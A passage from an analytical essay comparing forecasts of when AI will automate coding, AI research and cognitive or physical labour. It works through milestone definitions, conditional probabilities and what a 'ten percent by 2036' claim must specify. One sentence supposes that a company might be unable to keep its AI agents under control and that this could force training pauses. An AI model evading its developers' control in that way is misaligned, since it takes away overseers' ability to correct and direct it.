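For 2025, Cotra overestimated AI's scores on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. For 2026, her median forecast for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 169. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September, so technical progress has been close to her forecast.

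### The AI Futures Project's steps

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead use different milestones:

- An *automated coder* exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- *Superintelligence* surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

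The automated coder milestone is Cotra's parity milestone limited to coding. A company with an automated coder might still lose a good deal by firing its human engineers, even though the name suggests they have nothing left to contribute. The definition of top-expert-dominating AI is looser than Cotra's, because "virtually all" allows some exceptions and there is no explicit limit on cost.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project introduced a simple way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. It starts from the factor *u* by which AI speeds up coding today and assumes that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months. If an automated coder corresponds to a factor of *U*, the wait in months is

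*d* × log<sub>2</sub>((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present factor of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required factor of 20. The wait is then 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19), or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Changed input | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Present factor of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
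| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Required factor of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Present factor of 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The present factor has the largest effect, even though it describes something already happening. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026, and Kokotajlo thinks they probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of the range from a study by METR, which tests AI systems. METR thinks its result is too low, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

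The AI Futures Project also extrapolates from AI companies' revenue and from the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple calculation before he chose his inputs for it. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if separate teams had reached the same dates.

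In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. The project's August update moved its forecasts slightly earlier. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was then less than two and a half years away, or early 2029 at the latest. So Kokotajlo expects AI to progress from coding to nearly all cognitive work within about a year.

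In Halstead's model, the probability of an automated coder was 70 percent by January 2030 and almost 90 percent by January 2035. He considered this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent, partly because AI's judgment and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit its usefulness. Lifland also places his forecast later than the model's output, to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for shortages of training data.

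### Assuming that nobody slows progress down

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, for example without a government stepping in to slow it. The project's earlier documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Part of any change in the forecasts since April may therefore come from a change in what was being forecast.

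A forecast of what will actually happen has to include worlds where progress slows. Suppose that there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown and that it would cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from Halstead's 60 percent to 30. The overall probability would be

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.51, or 51 percent.

AI companies have already slowed some of their work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until August 28. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

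It is unclear whether these pauses break the project's assumption. The companies could have continued, so progress was slower than it might have been. But if a company cannot keep its AI agents under control, building better safeguards may be technically necessary. A two-week delay hardly affects a forecast for 2030, but an indefinite pause might. If no automated coder exists by January 2030, people will have to settle this question before they can count the result against Halstead.

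The assumption also makes the project's numbers harder to compare with others. Metaculus forecasters and Cotra, in her probabilities for 2026, predict what will actually happen. Greenblatt says his forecasts include ordinary regulation but probably not aggressive policies to slow AI, and that leaving those out may be a mistake. Some of the difference between the project's early dates and later ones elsewhere may therefore come from assumptions about policy rather than beliefs about technology.

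### Greenblatt's 30 and 26 percent

In early 2026 Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to a little under 30 percent. The new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had exceeded his expectations, and he had seen AI complete programming projects that would take people months or years.

He gives parity in AI research a 30 percent chance by the end of 2028 and full automation a 26 percent chance. Parity means that the leading company would do better to fire everyone who works on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. Full automation means that firing them all would slow progress by only about 5 percent. Cotra's threshold, a slowdown of 25 percent, lies between these two conditions, so his probability for her milestone should be between 26 and 30 percent.

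The small difference between Greenblatt's numbers implies a short delay between parity and full automation. If parity arrives by the end of 2028, the chance that full automation also arrives by then is 26/30, or 87 percent. A fixed delay of about three months would give this result if parity were equally likely to arrive in any month of 2027 and 2028. But Greenblatt warns that his numbers are unstable, and changing either by a few points would alter the delay considerably.

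Greenblatt's median for research parity is early 2031, and his median for top-expert-dominating AI is around three and a half years later. If parity arrives before 2035, however, he expects a typical wait of only about 1.75 years between the two. The medians are further apart because, as with the Metaculus forecasts, some possible delays are very long. He also thinks the next step will probably follow faster if parity comes early.

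He also forecasts parity in all the work needed to build AI systems and win wars, with a median of late 2034. This is close to his median for top-expert-dominating AI, but neither milestone requires the other. In the comments on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he explained that if AI improves very quickly, it will surpass the experts before anyone has built enough robots for parity. If it improves slowly, people could build many capable robots and automated factories while AI is still no better than some humans at important skills.

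| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | 50% by early 2030 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | 50% by mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Top-expert-dominating AI | 50% by early 2029 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2030 |
| Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | 30% by end of 2028, 50% by early 2031 |
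| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | 26% by end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | Top-expert-dominating AI | 50% by about mid-2034 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI production and war | 50% by late 2034 |

The coder medians for Kokotajlo and Lifland are from April. Every milestone in the table has at least an even chance by 2036 in these forecasts, so they all agree with a claim of "at least ten percent by 2036". With a deadline of 2028 or 2030, the choice of milestone matters much more.

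Other comparisons apply one definition to all of these forecasters. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the medians of Cotra, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others for the automation of most purely cognitive work. FutureSearch concedes that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. Cotra's medians for research and production parity are more than two years apart, so using one in place of the other could create or hide a disagreement of that size. The chart is more reliable for showing how each person's view changed. Everyone on it who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

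### Why the steps might follow one another quickly

Automated AI research can speed up its own improvement. Cotra argues that at parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, so she expects supremacy within a year. The AI they develop could probably learn new skills, such as operating robots, mining ore and making chips, from far less data than current systems need. Automating production would then mainly require building enough machines for AI to control.

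Progress could accelerate even if AI never fully automated coding or developed better research judgment than any human. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

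The feedback is weaker if AI can speed up only some parts of research. Greenblatt tested this by building software that organizes AI agents into teams and giving the teams large projects. On two programming projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth. On a hard AI research problem, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

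Greenblatt attributes much of the difference to how easily the agents could check their work. A program either passes a test or fails, so an agent can fix its mistakes one after another. Many experiments in AI research use expensive computing time, and interpreting them takes judgment. He thinks AI's judgment is improving considerably more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. At the current pace, he expects AI to need at least several years to use costly experiments as well as the best human researchers do. But he thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninspired research, which very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could accelerate.

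A commenter on his post argued that growth in computing power matters more than the extra labor AI provides. On this view, AI helps researchers find the easy improvements that a given amount of computing power makes possible, but not the hard ones. An advance that would otherwise come in 2029 might arrive in 2028, while one due in 2035 would arrive in 2034 at the earliest. Early advances could then come close together, with much longer gaps between later ones.

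The AI Futures Project has also added to its model the time needed to train a new AI system before an improved method has any effect, which makes very fast progress after the automated coder somewhat less likely. Halstead goes further and gives a 25 percent chance that unknown obstacles will prevent the step from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI from happening in under six months. But the model leaves out AI that designs better chips and builds chip factories, and he thinks including it would make a delay of more than five years quite unlikely.

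### The robots that self-sufficient AI would need

The case for a long gap is strongest where AI has to act in the physical world. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than AGI and considered it plausible within 5 to 10 years. She later debated it with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they used the same definition but gave very different forecasts. Cotra thought such AI was more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median forecast was 50 years, and he gave it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening.

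A claim of "at least ten percent by 2036" therefore agrees with Cotra's forecast and contradicts Lee's, and the definition does not explain this difference. But Lee had also written that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, so he could consistently accept the claim for a purely cognitive milestone and reject it for self-sufficient AI.

Cotra's own forecasts are harder to reconcile. Parity in AI production implies adequacy, the ability of machines to keep making AI systems without humans. If adequacy is roughly the same as self-sufficiency, her mid-2032 median for production parity means that her median for self-sufficient AI should be no later. But in the debate she also described her view as a 50 percent chance within ten years, or by about 2036. Perhaps she was using a round number, or perhaps she thinks AI must do more to survive indefinitely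 than to produce some output alone. Even the later date is a large change from 2021, when she gave transformative AI only a 12 to 15 percent chance by 2036.

**Useful robots.** Lee argued that human hands are far better than robotic ones at tasks such as picking up an object without crushing it. Robots also run out of power quickly and need frequent repairs, while a human body can work for decades. Cotra thought poor control systems were the larger problem, as they had been for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

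Lee expected it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Cotra asked whether steady doubling in production would justify extrapolating the trend, and spoke of needing millions of robots. If production started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled every year, it would reach one million a year in about 7 years, 100 million in 13 and a billion in 17. Under these assumptions, a few million robots would be available by 2036, but not hundreds of millions.

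Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* explains why current growth is weak evidence for such a projection. Doubling production is much easier from a few hundred robots than from 500,000, and most buyers now want humanoid robots for research or marketing. Still, production is growing faster than it did for many other products at a similar stage, and manufacturers have not yet invested much in automated assembly lines.

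**Slow adoption.** Lee had visited delivery robots on a university campus six years earlier and expected them to spread everywhere soon. The company behind them grew, but its robots remained uncommon, even though he knew of no major breakthrough they still needed. He suspected maintenance costs and low profits had slowed their spread. Self-driving taxis need factories and regulatory approval even after the technology works.

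Lee suggested that if everyone who works in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks, because some of the workers' knowledge is unwritten. Cotra answered that demand for AI chips gives companies a strong reason to train AI on that knowledge. More capable AI could also learn by experimenting, as long as early mistakes were not disastrous.

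A machine might do 99 percent of the work at a Chilean mine, but somebody would still have to be there to do the rest. Lee thought the world has a great many such tasks, in too many places for a small group to handle.

Cotra therefore asked about a weaker milestone, a population of AI systems sustained by a thousand unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces who follow the AI's instructions. Lee doubted so few people would be enough and guessed it would take tens of millions. With enough people, he thought, this milestone could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace human workers.

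Cotra mentioned a route that might not need humanoid robots, in which very advanced AI could direct laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee did not rule this out but thought the technology might take decades to develop. They disagreed about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than any human could invent something radically new, which is also the main uncertainty in the feedback argument.

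### What OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in September 2026

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Cotra's near-full automation would still allow people to set broad goals, but she had in mind goals that would take a team years, while OpenAI's claim is about tasks of a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. If OpenAI fired its researchers, it would lose that help and the people who choose the tasks. It has not shown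 that its progress would then slow by less than 25 percent, let alone by less than Greenblatt's 5 percent.

Later that month Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so rating errors could affect the result.

The share of work that AI leads, 26 percent, also doesn't measure how much Anthropic would lose without its researchers or without AI. If humans contributed something indispensable to the other 74 percent, such as choosing which large experiments to run, all progress could stop without them, and Anthropic would not have reached even adequacy. If the agents could do that work badly but well enough for progress to continue, Anthropic would have reached adequacy without anyone noticing. Parity would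 require Anthropic to lose more by giving up AI than by giving up its researchers.

Anthropic made a much bolder forecast in March 2025, when it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt argued in late 2025 that AI matching its description could automate AI research almost completely, along with most office work that people can do remotely. He gave this about a 6 percent chance by early 2027, as Redwood Research reported. To test the forecast, he worked out how it could come true. In this schedule, by September 2026 AI would make research engineers about five times faster and complete most engineering tasks that take people many months. It would then automate AI research in February 2027, a month before powerful AI arrives.

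Outsiders have little information for checking either company's progress. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research center CSET, finds that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to publish. Recent transparency laws do not focus on automated AI research, although policymakers could require companies to report more about it.

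## What a ten percent floor has to specify

Readers can't check the claim that "every credible forecast gives advanced AI at least ten percent by 2036" against published forecasts without knowing which milestone "advanced AI" refers to. The claim also omits several other details that can move a forecast across the ten percent line.

### Some milestone, a named milestone or every milestone

The sentence has three possible meanings:

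- *Some milestone:* each forecaster gives ten percent or more to at least one kind of advanced AI, which may be a different kind for each forecaster.
- *A named milestone:* all forecasters give ten percent or more to the same kind, such as AI that automates AI research.
- *Every milestone:* all forecasters give ten percent or more to every kind on an agreed list.

The claim that every forecaster gives at least ten percent to some milestone depends only on each forecaster's highest probability. If the claim covers every milestone, it depends only on the lowest. Someone whose probabilities range from 2 to 75 percent across milestones is consistent with the first claim but refutes the second.

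The table compares several forecasts with the ten percent line. Most of its figures for 2036 are interpolations or extrapolations from the published answers.

| Forecast | At least 10% by 2036 | Below 10% by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel experts, 2026 | Technology of the millennium, 25% | Technology of the epoch, 8% |
| Metaculus, 2026 | First general AI, 75% | None of its four milestones |
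| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, 29% | Every occupation, just under 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Four tests, 24% | Growth above 15%, 5% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | None | Four tests, 7%; labor-replacing AGI, 4%; growth above 15%, 1% |
| Timothy B. Lee, 2026 | No number given | Self-sufficient AI, under 10% |

Any one entry in the last column refutes the every-milestone claim. The some-milestone claim can still hold, as it does for the panel's experts, who give one level of impact well over a ten percent chance and probably give the next level less than that.

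Refuting the some-milestone claim is much harder, because it requires a forecaster who is below ten percent on every milestone in the list. Lee's forecast does not refute it, since he has given no number for purely cognitive milestones. Only the superforecasters of 2022 qualify, and their forecast for the four tests is the closest to ten percent. 80,000 Hours reports that they gave AI a 25 percent chance of meeting that milestone by 2048. A straight line between their 5 percent for 2035 and that 25 percent gives 6.5 percent for 2036, still below ten. If the claim covers only forecasts from 2026, no forecast in the table refutes it.

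The claim about reaching at least one milestone is also nearly uninformative if the list includes easy milestones. Metaculus forecasters give weakly general AI more than a 75 percent chance by 2036, but that forecast is compatible with almost any view about the economy.

Whether the claim of a ten percent floor is true depends on the milestone. For automated AI research, none of the forecasters compared here is below ten percent by 2036, but they are few and they influence one another. For AGI, the superforecasters of 2022 were below ten percent, and so was the 8 percent estimate from the history of AI research that Karnofsky cited in 2021. For self-sufficient AI, Lee's forecast is enough to refute the claim.

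The word "credible" can make any of these claims impossible to refute. If a speaker dismisses Lee as not credible because his number is low, every remaining forecast will be high. The speaker has to choose the forecasters before looking at their answers, for example by their record or profession.

### When ten percent carries over to the next milestone

Suppose that milestone B cannot happen unless A does, and that A has probability *p* by the end of 2036. The probability of B by then is *p* × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the chance that B also happens by the end of 2036 if A does. For B to reach ten percent,

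P(B | A) ≥ 0.10 / *p*.

If *p* is below ten percent, B cannot reach ten percent at all.

Both milestones have the same deadline, so P(B | A) depends on how much time is left after A. Suppose that A is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the ten years before the deadline, that B ever follows with probability *q*, and that it then takes exactly *D* years. B meets the deadline only if A arrives in the first 10 − *D* years, so P(B | A) = *q* × (10 − *D*) / 10. B therefore reaches ten percent only if

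*D* ≤ 10 − 1 / (*p* × *q*).

| Probability of A by 2036 | Required P(B \| A) | Longest delay if B always follows | Longest delay if B follows half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/8 | 8.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 30% | 1/3 | 6.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 15% | 2/3 | 3.3 years | impossible |

**From automated research to AGI.** Halstead gives an automated coder an 80 percent chance by January 2035 if nobody slows AI down. Coding is only part of AI research, but suppose a forecaster gives automated research an 80 percent chance by the end of 2036. The probability of AGI then reaches ten percent even if AGI takes more than eight years to follow.

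An earlier deadline makes the same step much harder. Greenblatt of Redwood Research previously gave a 15 percent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. At that probability, AGI would reach ten percent by the same date only if it followed in time in at least two thirds of cases. At 30 percent, close to his later estimate, one third would be enough. If research automation is equally likely at any moment in 2027 and 2028 and AGI always follows, the delay between them can be at most 8 months at 15 percent and 16 months at 30 percent.

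The panel's answers imply a roughly 12 to 15 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Even at 15 percent, the chance of AI-driven explosive growth by then reaches ten percent only if such growth is very likely to follow AGI and does so within about three years. If it follows AGI only half the time, its chance can't exceed 7.5 percent, even with no delay. If the chance of AGI is 30 percent and the delay is fixed at four years, explosive growth must follow AGI in at least 56 percent of cases to reach the ten percent floor.

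Probabilities also shrink quickly over two steps. A forecaster who gives automated research an 80 percent chance, and each of the next two steps a one-in-three chance of happening in time, gives explosive growth a chance of just under 9 percent (0.80 × 1/3 × 1/3).

If B can also happen without A, the requirement is weaker. Let *r* be the probability of B by the deadline if A does not happen. Then B reaches ten percent if

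P(B | A) ≥ (0.10 − (1 − *p*) × *r*) / *p*.

If *p* is 15 percent and *r* is 5 percent, the required P(B | A) falls from 67 percent to 38 percent. This version suits the step from automated research to AGI because the panel's definition of AGI does not strictly require automated research.

### Dates, conditions and judges

A ten percent floor has to specify an exact deadline, because "by 2036" can mean before the year starts or before it ends. Karnofsky's original claim, made in May 2016, covered the next 20 years, which end in May 2036. On the curve fitted to the panel's answers, the probability of AGI rises from 12 percent at the end of 2035 to 14 percent a year later. For the 2023 survey's "every occupation" milestone, moving the deadline from 2036 to 2037 raises the probability to ten percent.

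In a footnote on transformative AI, Open Philanthropy wrote that the impact need not occur within the forecast period, as long as developments in AI had more or less "locked in" that impact by then. It compared this to the Industrial Revolution, whose eventual effects may have been nearly guaranteed by 1810, although most came later. Under this definition, a forecaster could insist in 2036 that transformative AI had arrived while the economy still looked ordinary, and nobody could settle the matter for decades. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) dated AGI to a more definite moment, the development of a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5 percent who has access to experts.

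**The date of the forecast.** A 10 percent floor may no longer hold years after the forecast was made. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 gave advanced AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, spread evenly over the 20 years. If it has not arrived by 2026 and nothing else has changed the forecaster's mind, the remaining probability is 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3 percent. AI has progressed quickly since 2016 and many forecasters have raised their estimates, but a claim about the probability as of 2026 has to cite those newer estimates.

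A ten percent floor has to specify the conditions it assumes. Some forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down or that science continues undisturbed. If a forecaster gives 12 percent under such an assumption and thinks a disruption would rule out the milestone, the overall probability falls below ten percent once the chance of disruption exceeds one in six.

A claim that every forecast is above ten percent has to specify whether a survey of 1,000 people counts as one forecast or as 1,000. A group's mean can be above ten percent while its median is far below, as with some of the 2023 survey's answers about "every occupation". Neither figure shows that every member of the group is above ten percent.

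Karnofsky gave two floors in 2016: at least 10 percent with moderate robustness, and at least 1 percent with high robustness. He presumably meant that further argument could more easily persuade him to go below 10 percent than below 1 percent. People who cite only the 10 percent floor leave out how unsure he was of it.

A ten percent floor has to specify who decides whether a system meets the milestone, because a vote, a committee and each person's own judgment can give different answers about the same system. The judge also has to exist at the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is due to end in 2028, so somebody else would have to rule on a claim about 2036.

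### Objections to being so particular about milestones

Some forecasters would answer that the choice of milestone hardly matters because the milestones will come so close together. If AI takes over AI research, it could develop the remaining abilities within a year or two, so forecasts for one milestone and the next would be almost the same. Greenblatt's estimates of 30 percent for parity in AI research by the end of 2028 and 26 percent for full automation fit this view.

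The objection is largely right for forecasters who expect early milestones, if the deadline is 2036. Someone who gives automated research an 80 percent chance needs to give the next step only a one-in-eight chance to reach ten percent. The objection is weaker for near deadlines. Cotra, for example, estimated 10, 5 and 2.5 percent for three milestones by the end of 2026. The objection also assumes that later milestones follow quickly, which is one of the main questions in dispute. Economists expected that more than a decade after AI surpassed humans at most tasks, growth would be only 3.5 percent a year. A forecaster who expects a rapid sequence should therefore state P(B | A), the probability of the later milestone given the earlier one, so that others can dispute it.

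Skeptics can produce a low number by making the definition stricter. If a definition has ten requirements, and each has a 79 percent chance of being met given that the earlier ones are, the chance of meeting all ten is 9.5 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used ten steps to estimate a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

A low probability for a demanding milestone can be reasonable, but it is not evidence against an easier one. If transformative AGI requires AGI, a 0.4 percent probability of transformative AGI implies only that the probability of AGI is at least 0.4 percent. The strict definition alone does not explain the low estimate, since even the most cautious of the contest's judges gave AGI a probability of about 10 percent under the same wording.

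Proponents can raise an estimate in the opposite way, by counting more developments as advanced AI. If any one of three independent developments would count and each has a 4 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5 percent. This is legitimate if all three would matter about equally for whatever the forecast is meant to inform, but misleading if one would matter much less, such as a chatbot that passes a test.

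Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting sites probably produce earlier dates because they need narrow, verifiable criteria, and narrow criteria are easier to meet. That explanation only partly fits Metaculus, because its robot requirement could make its date for general AI later.

Readers may also take a definition to mean something weaker than the forecaster intended. Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered its definition of transformative AI misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard about a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale it had in mind, Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The Industrial Revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the world wars did. Someone who has the smaller change in mind may accept a ten percent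 floor for transformative AI without thinking the larger change is that likely.

Forecasters can guard against both kinds of manipulation by giving probabilities for two milestones, one clearly stricter than the other. Readers can then see how much the estimate depends on the definition.

### Matching the milestone to the decision

The original floor supported a decision about grants. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* cited it as a reason to consider the field important. An impact milestone suited that purpose because a funder deciding whether a problem is worth attention cares more about the size of the possible change than about which skill causes it. A floor was enough if the grants would be worthwhile at any probability of ten percent or more.

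Other decisions need other milestones. Sarma and colleagues report that participants' recommendations in 2024 policy exercises varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. They propose tying security policy to what AI can do and labor policy to its observed effects on the economy.

A security agency that wants to prevent AI from helping terrorists design a pathogen needs a forecast for that particular ability. A model with the ability is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if its developer never sells it, and it might exist long before AGI by any definition. If the agency relied on a forecast for AGI or economic growth, it could act years too late.

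Employment forecasts are more useful to a labor ministry planning unemployment benefits. The ministry can adjust benefits once job losses appear in the statistics, but it has to prepare the system beforehand. If the necessary laws and offices take five years to set up, it must start by 2031 to be ready for job losses in 2036. Sarma and colleagues warn that waiting for the statistics could fail if AI replaced many office workers at once.

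They also suggest signs that should make planners reconsider later dates, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. By early 2026, Greenblatt's agents had done months' worth of work on programs that were easy to check, but far less on a hard AI research problem. Whether this sign has already appeared depends on the kind of project, so a trigger for action needs a definition as careful as a forecast's.

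### A version that can be checked

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt rewrote Anthropic's loosely worded prediction so that events could prove it true or false. He gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all but wished it had been more precise and had included earlier milestones.

A floor claim needs a slightly different treatment, because events alone cannot refute a probability of ten percent. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2036, that is what someone who gave it ten percent expected. But anyone can check whether forecasters gave that number. The sentence about "every credible forecast" could become:

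> In a survey completed by December 31, 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives at least a 10 percent chance that a company will sell a qualifying AI system by December 31, 2036. To qualify, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Experts must allow for wars, regulation and anything else that could delay such a system. Three judges named in the survey, with replacements chosen in advance, will decide by majority in 2037 whether any system qualified in time.

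A single survey question would settle this claim. It is probably true, since the panel's earlier answers imply about 12 to 15 percent, but the margin is small and the estimate is rough. The speaker could restore the word "every" only by publishing a list of forecasters in advance and asking each of them the same question. One answer below ten percent would then refute that stronger claim.
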